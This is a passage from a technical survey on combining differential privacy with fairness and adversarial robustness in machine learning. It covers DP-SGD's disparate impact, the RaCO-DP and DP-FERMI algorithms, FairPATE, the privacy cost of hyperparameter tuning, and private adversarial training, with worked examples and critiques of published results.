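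For very small groups, some of the harm comes from the privacy guarantee itself. Suppose the hospital has five patients from a group and trains with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Removing all five changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Whatever algorithm the hospital uses, the model can depend only weakly on these patients, so it can't learn much that is true only of them. With 500 patients and ε = 6, the factor is e^3000, which is no restriction in practice. If the model performs badly on that larger group, the cause is the training method, and a better one might help. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) studies how the conflict depends on the sizes and frequencies of subgroups, without assuming a particular kind of model.

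### Always private and always fair

Researchers have also studied whether privacy and fairness are compatible even in principle. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) examined whether one classifier can satisfy both DP and equalized odds, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates. They constructed a case in which an algorithm that is private and always fair must return a constant classifier, which gives every patient the same answer. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal (2020) extended this impossibility result to approximate fairness, under any reasonable definition of fairness.

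These results assume DP with δ = 0 and require every model the algorithm could return to be fair. Roughly, the argument is that DP with δ = 0 never allows an outcome to be possible on one dataset and impossible on another. If the algorithm returns a model h with probability p on dataset D, it must return h with probability at least p·e^(−kε) on any dataset that differs from D by k records. If it can return a model for one hospital, it can therefore return that model for every other hospital, so it may only use models that would be fair in all of them.

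Now suppose h flags the patients with a positive blood test. At a hospital where all the healthy patients in group 0 test positive and all the healthy patients in group 1 test negative, h would have a false positive rate of 100% in group 0 and 0% in group 1. Because such a hospital is possible, the algorithm may never return h at any hospital. The same reasoning excludes every model that treats some patients differently from others. Only "flag everyone" and "flag no one" remain, and their accuracy is the share of patients who are sick and the share who are healthy, respectively.

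A slack γ doesn't avoid the problem, since the gap in the imagined hospital is 100 percentage points. *Trade offs between fairness and privacy machine learning*, which presents Agarwal's theorem, states it for algorithms that are guaranteed to output an approximately fair classifier. The argument no longer works if the algorithm may be unfair on rare occasions. Suppose it returns h half the time on D, with ε = 1, and 100 records would have to change before h became unfair. DP then requires it to return h on the changed dataset with a probability of at least about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is negligible.

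So the theorems rule out guaranteeing approximate fairness on every run, but not achieving it with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that guarantee both DP and equalized odds. The theorems don't cover DP-SGD because its δ is above zero, but it still can't guarantee fairness on every run, since Gaussian noise can in principle move θ anywhere. Experiments are needed to measure how much unfairness private training causes in practice.

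### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured fairness as accuracy parity, meaning equal accuracy across groups. In their most detailed experiment, which used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, they cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, which the model rarely confuses with 8s. DP-SGD with ε = 6.23 reached 98% on the 2s but only 77% on the 8s.

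Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with clipping but no noise, and the same with noise but no clipping. The gradients help to explain why the combination is so much worse. In ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s started at 12, against less than 3 for the other digits, and all of them fell below 1 within ten passes through the data. With clipping at 1 and noise, the gradient for the 8s rose to 170 and was still at 110 after 60 passes, while that of the other digits fell to 11. The 8s needed much larger corrections than the other digits, but clipping limited every image to the same maximum influence. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so their combined gradient after clipping was at most about 3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in each of the network's 431,000 coordinates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that clipping alone still lets the 8s adjust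 parts of the network that other digits don't use, and that adding noise drowns out these adjustments.

Private training had similar effects in more realistic tasks. A classifier of gender from photographs, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. A classifier of the sentiment of tweets, trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, lost far more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. The tweet task was partly artificial, because private training was so slow that the researchers added an emoji revealing the sentiment to 90% of the tweets to make them easier to classify.

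There were also exceptions. Private training worked well for reptiles in a model that sorted photographs of plants and animals, even though reptiles were relatively rare. A private model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts did better than the ordinary one for users with very small vocabularies, because it tended to predict extremely common words. Larger batches narrowed the gap on MNIST but used more of the privacy budget.

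### Why later studies disagree

Some later studies gave reasons to expect a smaller effect. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Mangold and others that the changes DP causes in group fairness measures shrink as the model's margins grow. A patient's margin is the distance between their score and the threshold for a flag. Suppose the noise in training changes nobody's score by more than 0.05. Then only patients within 0.05 of the threshold can receive a different decision. If they make up 4% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, the demographic parity gap can change by at most 14 percentage points. However, patients whom the model fits badly are presumably more likely to be near the threshold, so the bound may be weakest for the groups that most need it.

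Berrada and others reported in 2023 that private models that generalise well show little gap between groups. That is plausible, but good average performance can't be enough, because the private MNIST model classified 98% of the 2s correctly and misclassified almost a quarter of the 8s. The model also has to generalise well within the small group, which private training makes difficult.

De Oliveira and others argued in the same year that much of the reported harm came from poor settings. Earlier experimenters had reused settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that they had chosen for ordinary training rather than for DP-SGD. De Oliveira and others found that private training need not widen the performance gap between groups when its settings are chosen for it. But they measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative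 one, rather than by accuracy. They also measured demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions to be correct in each group.

Demelius and colleagues tested this claim by training small networks on four tabular datasets of personal records and two image datasets, mostly with ε = 5. The table shows which gaps were significantly wider under DP-SGD than under ordinary training when both used the settings that gave ordinary training its best accuracy.

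| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income, by sex | wider | wider | wider |
| LSAC, bar exam results, by sex | not wider | not wider | not wider |
| COMPAS, re-arrest, by sex | wider | not wider | not wider |
| ACSEmployment, employment, by vision difficulty | not wider | wider | wider |
| CelebA, gender from faces, by eyeglasses | wider | not wider | wider |
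| MNIST, digits 2 and 8 | wider | not applicable | not applicable |

Accuracy parity gives the most support to the original finding, with wider gaps on four of the six datasets, but no two measures agree on every dataset. They diverge widely in the COMPAS row, where at least one private model predicted "no re-arrest" for everybody. That model has no gap in demographic parity or equalized odds, but it has a large accuracy gap. Its prediction is right more often for women than for men because a smaller share of women in the data were re-arrested. When a very strict privacy budget makes a model useless in this way, some measures of its fairness can improve as a result.

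A wider accuracy gap also needn't mean that the minority is worse off. On Adult, 12% of the women and 31% of the men earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right for 88% of the women and 69% of the men. Although women are the smaller group in the data, the model is probably more accurate for them. AUC can also stay the same while accuracy falls, because a model may rank people as well as before but give them scores on the wrong side of the threshold. On Adult, the accuracy gap widened significantly but the AUC gap did not.

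The size of the effect varies too. Under ordinary training on Adult, accuracy was 85.6% with a gap of 11.3 percentage points between the sexes. DP-SGD with the reused settings lowered accuracy to 84.9% and widened the gap to 12.0 points. Settings chosen for DP-SGD gave 85.3% and 11.8 points. These differences are statistically significant but tiny beside the loss of about 20 points on the MNIST 8s. (The tests compared five training runs of each model and made no correction for the number of comparisons, so single entries in the table deserve little weight.)

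Choosing settings for private training always improved overall accuracy, but its effect on fairness was mixed. It removed the extra accuracy gap on COMPAS, reduced it on Adult, and made no significant difference on CelebA or MNIST. Demelius and colleagues also reanalysed de Oliveira's results and found that, with unadjusted settings, private training significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets. Adjusting the settings removed the extra gap on one of them but not on Adult. Better settings are therefore worth having but don't reliably close the gap. Searching for them also causes some privacy loss, which the reported ε = 5 doesn't include. A variant of DP-SGD that scales all gradients by the same factor, so that large ones keep their relative weight, was not reliably fairer either.

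The original claim therefore seems right for groups that are rare and hard to learn, at least with small networks, but it is too strong as a general statement about DP and fairness. Anyone who trains privately should measure the gap that matters for their decision, because another measure may give the opposite result.

### Counting exposure as a burden

All of these studies concern how privacy affects the quality of predictions for each group. But groups can also differ in how much privacy they get. Although DP sets the same upper limit on risk for everyone, the actual risk within that limit varies, and Ferry and colleagues note that it is often higher for minority groups. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, proposes including this difference in the definition of fairness, so that a group that involuntarily bears more exposure should receive proportionally more benefit from the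 system.

Naidu measures benefit by the rate of positive decisions and exposure by overfitting, the difference between the group's accuracy on training data and on new data. A known result says that a simple kind of membership inference attack can't do better than this difference allows. The criterion is that the ratio

(rate of positive decisions) / (training accuracy − test accuracy)

should be the same for every group. Suppose a lender approves 20% of the applicants in each of two groups, and its model overfits by 2 percentage points on group 0 and 4 points on group 1. Demographic parity holds exactly, but the ratios are 10 and 5, so by Naidu's criterion the model is unfair to group 1. The two criteria can both hold only if the groups have equal overfitting, apart from trivial cases.

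On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, the demographic parity gap was smallest at ε = 5 and ε = 10, while the difference in Naidu's ratios was smallest with no privacy. On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap hardly changed with ε. African-Americans had greater exposure and a higher rate of harmful predictions, which Naidu calls a double disadvantage.

Reporting exposure by group is useful, but the ratio of positive decisions to exposure is an odd measure. On COMPAS, a "positive" decision is a prediction that somebody will reoffend, so equalising the ratio would mean giving more of this harm to the more exposed group. Reporting the two numbers separately is enough to show the double disadvantage. Even when a positive decision is a benefit, such as a loan, approving more loans seems a strange remedy for exposure that the trainer could reduce instead.

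The ratio is also unstable when its denominator, the measured overfitting, is small. A drop from 0.4 to 0.2 points doubles the ratio, and estimates for small groups can easily be wrong by more than 0.2 points. Naidu replaces any value below 0.1 points with 0.1, and warns that at ε = 0.1 the ratio is then no more informative than demographic parity. Stronger attacks can also succeed more often than the overfitting figure suggests. Naidu presents the principle of compensation as one moral position among several, and a reader who would rather equalise exposure directly can use the same measurements.

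### Do fairness interventions expose people?

Fairness can affect privacy in turn. Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that membership inference attacks worked better on models trained with fairness constraints than on the same kind of model without them. An intuitive explanation is that if the hospital has few minority patients and insists on equal error rates, the model may satisfy the constraint by memorising those patients' records. An attacker can then more easily tell that the records were in the training data. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* that Chang and Shokri's experiments used only one type of attack and mostly decision trees. The only test with neural networks used a single synthetic dataset.

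Tian and colleagues trained more than 400 neural classifiers on three datasets of face photographs, with nine majority images for every minority image. They used five fairness methods and up to six attacks, and measured fairness by equalized odds and bias amplification. The fair models resisted existing attacks better than the biased ones because the fairness methods raised the loss on most of the training images, making those images harder to distinguish from new ones. The fair models also leaked less information about people's sensitive attributes, since the methods tend to remove that information from the features the network extracts.

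This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the apparent resistance is partly due to weak attacks. Existing attacks work poorly on models with only two possible answers, where they reduce to a simple threshold on the score. Tian and colleagues then designed a more effective attack that compares the outputs of the biased model with those of the fair one. It works because a fairness intervention shifts the scores of training records differently from those of new records. The attack needs access to both models, which is plausible. If the hospital replaced a biased model after complaints, anyone who had saved the old model's answers could make the comparison.

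Suleymanov and colleagues looked at subgroups defined by both the sensitive attribute and the true outcome. An average over all records can hide an attack's higher success on a small subgroup. If an attack is right about 51% of the time for 95% of the records and 75% of the time for the other 5%, its average success is 52%, barely better than random guessing. Their main attack trains many models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which kind the target model resembles more. They adapted it to make these comparisons within each subgroup. They tested five fairness methods on decision trees, random forests and neural networks. The methods included reweighting the training data, imposing constraints during training and adjusting the finished model's outputs.

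They found that the effect on risk depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the fairness method. Chang and Shokri's result may therefore hold for the trees they mostly studied but not for fair models in general. A hospital can't infer the risk from its model's fairness, and would have to run attacks on the model for each subgroup.

DP keeps leakage within the limit set by ε and δ whatever fairness method is used, provided that every use of the records counts towards the privacy budget, including the steps that enforce fairness. In Suleymanov and colleagues' experiments, adding DP reliably made the attacks less successful. But accuracy fell to little better than guessing for some subgroups, often the under-represented ones, while it stayed acceptable for others.

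## Private training under a fairness limit

DP-SGD caps how much each record can add to the gradient sum, so it needs a loss with one term per record. The ordinary training loss L(θ) has this form, but a fairness limit does not because it compares rates across whole groups.

Suppose a batch contains four patients from group 1, and let pᵢ be the model's probability of flagging patient i. The group's flag rate is then (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4. Adding a fifth patient from the group adds the term p₅/5 and lowers the weight of each other patient from 1/4 to 1/5, so one record changes all five terms. Clipping each term to norm C therefore no longer limits the record's effect on the sum to C, and the usual noise may be too small to hide it. The multiplier λ, which sets how heavily the Lagrangian penalizes exceeding the limit, also leaks information, because its updates use the gap measured on the patients'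 records and every later training step depends on λ.

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with a small table of noisy counts. Its algorithm, RaCO-DP, adds this table to each step of gradient descent-ascent.

### One step of RaCO-DP

Each step has four parts:

1. Sample a batch. For each group, add up the patients' predicted probabilities of "flag" and of "no flag", and add random noise from a Laplace distribution to each total.
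2. For each patient, compute the gradient of the loss plus λ times the fairness term, using the noisy totals wherever the formula needs a group size.
3. Clip these gradients, sum them, add Gaussian noise and move θ, as in DP-SGD.
4. Compute the gap from the same noisy totals and update λ.

Say the flag rate in group 0 may exceed the rate in group 1 by at most γ = 0.05, and λ is currently 0.40. The batch has 400 patients from group 0 and 100 from group 1.

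| | Flag | No flag | Group size | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, true | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30.0% |
| Group 0, noisy | 123 | 279 | 402 | 30.6% |
| Group 1, true | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Group 1, noisy | 12 | 87 | 99 | 12.1% |

Each patient's two probabilities sum to 1 and go into a single row, so adding or removing a patient changes the table by 1 in total. Laplace noise of scale 2, which typically produces errors like those above, then gives the table a budget of 0.5 with respect to the batch. The cost with respect to the whole dataset is lower, because most records are not in the batch. (Yaghini and colleagues define neighbours by replacing a record, which could change the table by 2, so their values of ε fit the add-or-remove definition better.)

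After multiplying by the expected batch size of 500, the gradient for a patient in group 0 is

∇ℓᵢ + (0.40 × 500/402) ∇pᵢ ≈ ∇ℓᵢ + 0.50 ∇pᵢ

and for a patient in group 1 it is

∇ℓᵢ − (0.40 × 500/99) ∇pᵢ ≈ ∇ℓᵢ − 2.02 ∇pᵢ

A step in the opposite direction lowers the flag probabilities in group 0 and raises them in group 1. The privacy budget already accounts for the numbers 402 and 99, so each expression now depends on only one patient's record, and clipping works again.

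The noisy gap is 0.306 − 0.121 = 0.185, which exceeds the limit by 0.135. With a step size of 1, λ rises to 0.535. The true gap of 0.20 would have raised it to 0.55. This update causes no further privacy loss because it uses only the noisy table, and calculations on an already private output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. The fairness limit adds only one noisy table per step to ordinary DP-SGD.

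The table is less accurate for small groups. If the batch had contained only ten patients from group 1, one flagged and nine not, the same noise would have produced totals of 3 and 6 and a flag rate of 33%. The measured gap would have been slightly negative, and λ would have fallen to 0.32 even though the true gap was still 20 percentage points. Such errors partly average out over many steps, but they make the limit less reliable for small groups, which may be the ones it is meant to protect.

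The same method works for other limits. For equalized odds, the table has a row for each combination of group and true outcome. A limit on missed diagnoses needs only one row per true outcome. Several limits can share a table. Extra groups do not use more of the privacy budget, because each patient still falls into a single row, but they leave fewer patients in each row to outweigh the noise.

### Results on images and tabular data

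Yaghini and colleagues' largest model was a network with 6.4 million parameters, trained on CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. With gender as the sensitive attribute and ε = 1, it reached 90% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points, averaged over five runs. Training without privacy reached 95% accuracy, so the private model made twice as many errors, though they consider the two results close.

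The network also needed a different design because batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each image using averages over the batch, mixes records together much as a fairness limit does. A layer that rescales each image separately replaced it.

Privacy reduced accuracy less on tabular data. Yaghini and colleagues trained logistic regression, a much simpler model, on the Adult dataset and on data about credit card customers and people with Parkinson's disease, with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9. At any given demographic parity gap, RaCO-DP was more accurate than the earlier private methods, and it sometimes nearly matched training without privacy. They attribute this to datasets that were large relative to the number of parameters and to training that converged within a few dozen steps, so each step could use more of the budget.

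Another test is closer to the hospital's problem. On a dataset of risk factors for heart disease, a standard method with no limit on misses was 90% accurate but missed 90% of the positive cases. Lagrangian training with such a limit, but without privacy, missed 58% and was 87.5% accurate. RaCO-DP missed 60% at the same accuracy. Adding privacy thus raised the miss rate only slightly, but a model that misses 60% of positive cases is still of doubtful use. Tightening the limit beyond a certain point did not reduce the miss rate further.

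They also imposed demographic parity across 18 groups at once, using logistic regression on US census survey data, and reported a competitive balance of accuracy and fairness at ε = 1. On the Adult dataset, the trained models met their fairness limits on actual decisions, although training used smooth probabilities in place of decisions and the theory does not guarantee this result.

Very small privacy budgets reduced fairness more than accuracy. On Adult, accuracy fell from about 85% at ε = 1 to 82% at ε = 0.1 and 80% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the fairness limit had very little effect, with the demographic parity gap averaging about 0.17, close to the difference of 0.19 between men's and women's rates of high income in the data.

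The comparison with earlier methods is partly indirect. For DP-FERMI, the strongest of them, Yaghini and colleagues used published results from training that protected only the sensitive attribute, an easier requirement that if anything favours DP-FERMI. RaCO-DP was also much faster than DP-FERMI's public code. One step on Adult took 0.064 milliseconds, compared with 85 for that code and 0.037 for plain DP-SGD.

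### Why clipping can defeat the limit

Yaghini and colleagues tested the effect of clipping alone by training on the Adult dataset without noise and requiring a false negative rate of zero. The rate stayed above 60% when the clipping norm C was 2 or less, and training met the limit only once C reached 12.5. Training could meet looser limits with smaller norms.

Clipping interferes with how the Lagrangian enforces a limit. Normally λ rises until the term for the limit outweighs the loss. But clipping caps the norm of each patient's combined gradient at C, however high λ rises. Suppose the gradients of 25 ill patients and 75 healthy ones pull θ in opposite directions, and each healthy patient's gradient has norm 1. With C = 1, the ill patients' total pull is at most 25, against 75 for the healthy patients. With C = 12.5, it can reach 312.5, but raising C raises the noise in proportion.

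A demographic parity limit has a related problem when groups differ in size. In the worked example, the fairness term is four times as large for patients in group 1, the smaller group, as for those in group 0, so clipping will tend to shorten group 1's gradients first.

The convergence theorem does not show whether RaCO-DP meets its limits. It assumes unclipped gradients and an upper bound on the multipliers, while the experiments clip the gradients and leave the multipliers unbounded. Under the theorem's assumptions, training comes close at some step to an approximate stationary point, where no small change to θ would improve the penalised objective much. Because the multipliers are bounded, the penalty for breaking the limit is finite, so a stationary point may still break it.

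The error given by the theorem shrinks slowly as ε times the size of the smallest group grows. Ignoring logarithms, halving one of the error's two terms takes eight times as many people in that group, and halving the other takes sixteen times as many.

### Other places to put the noise

One could instead score every possible model and draw one at random, giving better models a higher chance. Ferry and colleagues describe a method by Cummings and others in which the score is the sum of a model's error and its unfairness. If one record can change a score s by at most Δ, choosing each model with probability proportional to exp(−εs/(2Δ)) is private. The models A, B and C from the earlier example score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20, so with ε = 1 and Δ = 0.01 the method picks C about 98% of the time. But it has to score every candidate, and a model with 6.4 million parameters would have 2 to the power of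 6.4 million candidates even if each parameter could take only two values.

Xu, Yuan and Wu (2019), in *Achieving Differential Privacy and Fairness in Logistic Regression*, add the noise to the objective. Their two methods, PFLR and PFLR\*, approximate the objective by a polynomial whose coefficients are sums over the records, then add Laplace noise to those coefficients. Suppose the polynomial is 100θ² − 40θ, which has its minimum at θ = 0.20, and the noise turns it into 105θ² − 48θ. The hospital can now minimise the noisy version exactly, which gives θ ≈ 0.23. This is safe because the solver uses only the noisy coefficients, not the records.

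PFLR adds a fairness penalty to the objective before adding noise. If the penalty is 10θ, the polynomial becomes 100θ² − 30θ. PFLR\* produces the same shift by drawing the linear coefficient's noise from a distribution centred on 10 instead of 0. The right shift depends on the records, so PFLR\* uses a small part of the privacy budget to estimate it. A follow-up, *Differentially Private and Fair Classification via Calibrated Functional Mechanism*, uses different amounts of noise for different attributes. Adding more noise to the coefficients that involve the sensitive attribute also weakens the model's dependence on it. According to Ferry and colleagues, the follow-up's Gaussian version, which allows δ above zero, was more accurate in every test.

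Noise in the objective can hurt the performance of even small models. In *Investigating Trade-offs in Utility, Fairness and Differential Privacy in Neural Networks*, Pannekoek and Spigler (2021) list PFLR\*'s result on Adult at ε = 0.1 as 74.9% accuracy with a gap of 0.003. Always answering "no" would do slightly better on both measures. For their own network, which is trained privately and has its decisions adjusted afterwards, they report 83.0% and a gap of 0.048. This appears to be the network that Ficiu and colleagues rebuilt with much worse results. Its reported accuracy before the fairness adjustment was about 84% whether ε was 0.1 or 100, which would be surprising if the noise matched the stated budgets.

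The approach is also hard to extend to large networks, because a quadratic in 6.4 million parameters has about 20 trillion coefficients, and each would need noise.

### A penalty that splits by record

DP-FERMI, by Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, replaces the gap between groups with a different measure of unfairness:

D = Σⱼ Σᵣ Pr(ŷ = j, A = r)² / (Pr(ŷ = j) · Pr(A = r)) − 1

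D measures how strongly decisions depend on the group, and it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. With two equally large groups and flag rates of 30% and 10%, D is 0.0625. With rates of 25% and 15%, the gap halves and D falls to a quarter of its previous value, about 0.0156.

D does not split into one term per record, but it has an equivalent min-max form that does. For a simpler example, let m be an average over the records. Its square, m², does not split by record either, but it equals the largest value of 2um − u² over all numbers u, and for any fixed u that expression is an average of one term per record. DP-FERMI keeps a small table of such auxiliary numbers, one for each combination of group and decision, and takes noisy gradient steps that adjust θ to lower the objective and the table to raise it. Because each record has its own term, batches give unbiased gradients, whereas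 RaCO-DP's estimates of the group rates can be biased.

Lowy and colleagues also prove that their method reaches an approximate stationary point, and its error shrinks faster than RaCO-DP's as the dataset grows. They assume that every group makes up at least a fixed share of the dataset. Their main privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive attribute, although the method extends to whole records.

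The practical disadvantage is that D has a fixed weight in the objective, so the trainer has to search for a weight that gives the required gap. RaCO-DP instead takes the gap as an input.

### Fairness in the votes of teachers

FairPATE builds on PATE, a private training method that adds noise to votes instead of gradients. PATE splits the private records into separate parts and trains a teacher model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, and PATE adds noise to the vote counts. A student model then learns from the resulting labels. Since one patient's record is used to train only one teacher, it can change only one vote on each example.

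*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) introduces FairPATE, which adds a fairness check to this process and rejects examples that would break the limit. Suppose the student's data so far contains 100 examples from each group, of which 30 are positive in group 0 and 20 in group 1, and the limit on the gap between the groups' positive rates is 0.10. Another positive example from group 0 would raise the gap to 0.107, so FairPATE would reject it.

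The rejections leave more privacy budget for labeling other examples. On two collections of face photographs, this made FairPATE more accurate than PATE with preprocessed data when the budget was large and the fairness limit was tight. In the other comparisons, the two did about equally well.

The hospital would need suitable public data, which may be hard to find for medical records. Small groups are also a problem, because with 100 teachers and 50 patients from a minority, at least half of the teachers are trained on no data from those patients. Even so, Ferry and colleagues cite a comparison in which accuracy losses differed less between groups with PATE than with DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy.

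### A joint objective without a privacy guarantee

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, come closest to a single objective for all three goals. They train three networks together. A generator transforms each record, a predictor predicts the outcome from the transformed record, and a discriminator tries to guess the person's gender from it. The generator minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error, the demographic parity gap and a penalty for letting the discriminator succeed. On the Adult dataset, the method reached 83.2% accuracy with a gap of only 0.016.

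The method has no differential privacy guarantee for any ε. Training neither caps a record's influence nor adds noise, so the networks could memorise individual patients. Ekanayake and colleagues measure privacy by how well an attacker can guess gender from the model's scores, which is closer to a fairness requirement. If the scores contain no information about gender, men and women receive positive decisions at the same rate, which is demographic parity.

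Their results show the difference between the two kinds of privacy. The attacker guessed gender correctly 89% of the time on Adult with PFairDP, which does use DP-SGD. This is compatible with PFairDP's guarantee, because DP does not stop a model's predictions from correlating with gender.

The attack figures are also hard to interpret. Ekanayake and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal, and their attacker was right 67% of the time on Adult. But about 68% of the people in that dataset are men, so an attacker who always guessed "male" would do just as well. On COMPAS, where always guessing "male" would be right 81% of the time, the attacker was right only 55% of the time. Either the attacker was poor or the test used rebalanced data, and in both cases the result is weak evidence about leakage. One of their runs with a term removed from the objective reaches 100% accuracy on COMPAS, which is not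 believable for predictions of reoffending and suggests that the inputs contained the answers.

### The privacy cost of tuning

All of these methods have settings to choose, and choosing them using private records weakens the privacy guarantee, as with PFairDP's search. Suppose private training has produced two models. The hospital publishes the first if its fairness gap on the patients' records is at most 0.05, and otherwise publishes the second. If one patient's record decides whether the gap is 0.0499 or 0.0501, an observer who knows both models and all the other records can tell from the choice whether that record is in the data, even though each training run was private.

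Adding up the privacy budgets of all the training runs accounts for their combined privacy loss, but *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes a tighter calculation. It treats the runs as one long training run, in which later passes through the data add less to the total than the first. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) notes that when δ is above zero, the total can grow with the square root of the number of runs. For 200 runs, the total would then be about 14 times the budget of a single run instead of 200 times, ignoring constants.

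Publishing only the best run can require a much smaller privacy budget. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) proves this for one tuning procedure, but the budget may still double or triple. If it rises from 1 to 3, an observer's suspicion of 50% can grow to 95% instead of 73%. The paper suggests stating two budgets, one for the final run and one that includes the tuning.

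*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* gives an example in which the true privacy loss from tuning is almost as high as the threefold bound, even though nobody outside sees the other runs, so a much lower bound cannot hold in every case. In *Constant-overhead Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022) claim an extra privacy loss that depends on neither the number of settings tried nor the privacy budget of a single run.

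A direct fairness limit should help because it replaces a search over weights, but RaCO-DP has its own settings, including two step sizes, two noise levels, the batch size and the clipping norm.

Yaghini and colleagues used 200 optimisation runs to search for good settings, then trained 20 new models. For each model, they kept the version with the highest validation accuracy among those that met the limits on the training data. This check is similar to the hospital's choice between two models. The stated budgets do not appear to include the search or the check, so a result reported at "ε = 1" probably has a total privacy loss above 1.

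Tuning the fairness limit on public data uses no privacy budget. This is easier with demographic parity because measuring it does not require true outcomes. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) trains for accuracy on labelled data and enforces demographic parity with unlabelled data. If the hospital had public records with the relevant features and the sensitive attribute, it could use them to compare any number of demographic parity limits. Measuring equalized odds also requires the true diagnoses, which are much less likely to be public.

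### Is the trade-off smaller than believed?

Yaghini and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between privacy and fairness may be less significant than researchers had believed. This seems right for demographic parity with large groups and simple models. Many of the earlier experiments compared private and ordinary training without any fairness limit, so they measured an uncontrolled gap between groups. RaCO-DP controls this gap with one noisy table per step, and the remaining loss of accuracy was small on several tabular datasets.

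A small demographic parity gap can hide careless decisions in one group, as Hardt and colleagues object. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's original finding was about accuracy within small groups, but the RaCO-DP experiments mainly report overall accuracy and whichever quantity the limit controls. They therefore don't show whether the accuracy problem in small groups has gone away.

Group size also matters for the fairness limit. The Adult dataset contains about 14,000 women, so a large batch includes hundreds of them, and an error of two or three in the table hardly matters. If a hospital had 50 patients from a minority, each batch would include only a handful of them, and the table could easily show the gap in the wrong direction.

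Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that privacy reduced performance more for the CelebA network than for logistic regression. Their results also don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because RaCO-DP is designed to meet a fairness limit but doesn't guarantee it on every run. A hospital with thousands of patients in each group and a simple model can probably have both privacy and demographic parity with little loss of performance. With a large network or a very small group, it should expect to give up some privacy, fairness or performance.

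## Resistance to altered inputs, with privacy and fairness

Resistance to altered inputs is easier to combine with DP-SGD than a fairness limit is. The objective of adversarial training is still an average with one term per record, which is the highest loss over alterations of that record within distance ρ. A fairness limit needs extra work because a group's flag rate depends on many records at once.

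### One step of adversarial training

Suppose the hospital measures two quantities, u and v, and its model computes the score s = θ₁u + θ₂v and the probability of illness 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Currently θ = (2, −1). An ill patient has u = 0.5 and v = 0.2, and the attacker can change each measurement by at most ρ = 0.1. A training step on this patient has two parts:

1. Find the worst alteration. Lowering u and raising v by 0.1 each gives (0.4, 0.3). The score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the probability of illness from 69% to 62%, so the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47.
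2. Update θ using the altered record. The gradient is about (−0.15, −0.11), so a step of size 1 moves θ to (2.15, −0.89).

After the step, the attacker's best alteration leaves the probability at 64%. Ordinary training would have used the gradient on the original record, about (−0.16, −0.06), and changed the second weight about half as much as this step did.

No simple formula gives the worst alteration for a neural network, so the trainer searches for it by repeatedly moving the input in a direction that raises the loss and pulling it back whenever the change exceeds ρ. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) used ten such moves for every image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each move changed a pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and the total change could not exceed 8/255. This search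 makes each training step require roughly eleven times as much computation.

### Adding DP-SGD

The altered version of a record depends only on that record and the current θ, so its gradient is still one patient's gradient and, after clipping, can change the sum by at most C. The search can use the current θ without additional privacy loss because θ is already a differentially private output. The privacy accounting is therefore the same as for ordinary DP-SGD.

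Bu, Li and Zhao proposed this combination in 2021 under the name DP-Adv. It replaces each record in a batch with exactly one altered version, then clips and adds noise as usual. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method, StoBatch, which adds noise to the records first and constructs the altered versions from the noisy records. According to Thakkar and colleagues, DP-Adv is more accurate and more robust than StoBatch.

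Thakkar and colleagues doubt that DP-Adv has a formal privacy guarantee, because a non-private optimiser produces the alterations. They seem to be mistaken as long as the search for each alteration uses no other patient's record, since the guarantee allows any computation on a single record before clipping. The guarantee would fail if the trainer designed one alteration for the whole batch. Keeping it would also require more noise if the trainer made five altered copies of each record and clipped them separately, because one patient could then move the sum by 5C.

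The combination is expensive in accuracy. Thakkar and colleagues trained small networks with each defence alone and with both, and measured these percentages of correct answers:

| Dataset and budget | Private only | Adversarial only | Adversarial only, under attack | Both | Both, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 73.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 47.0 |
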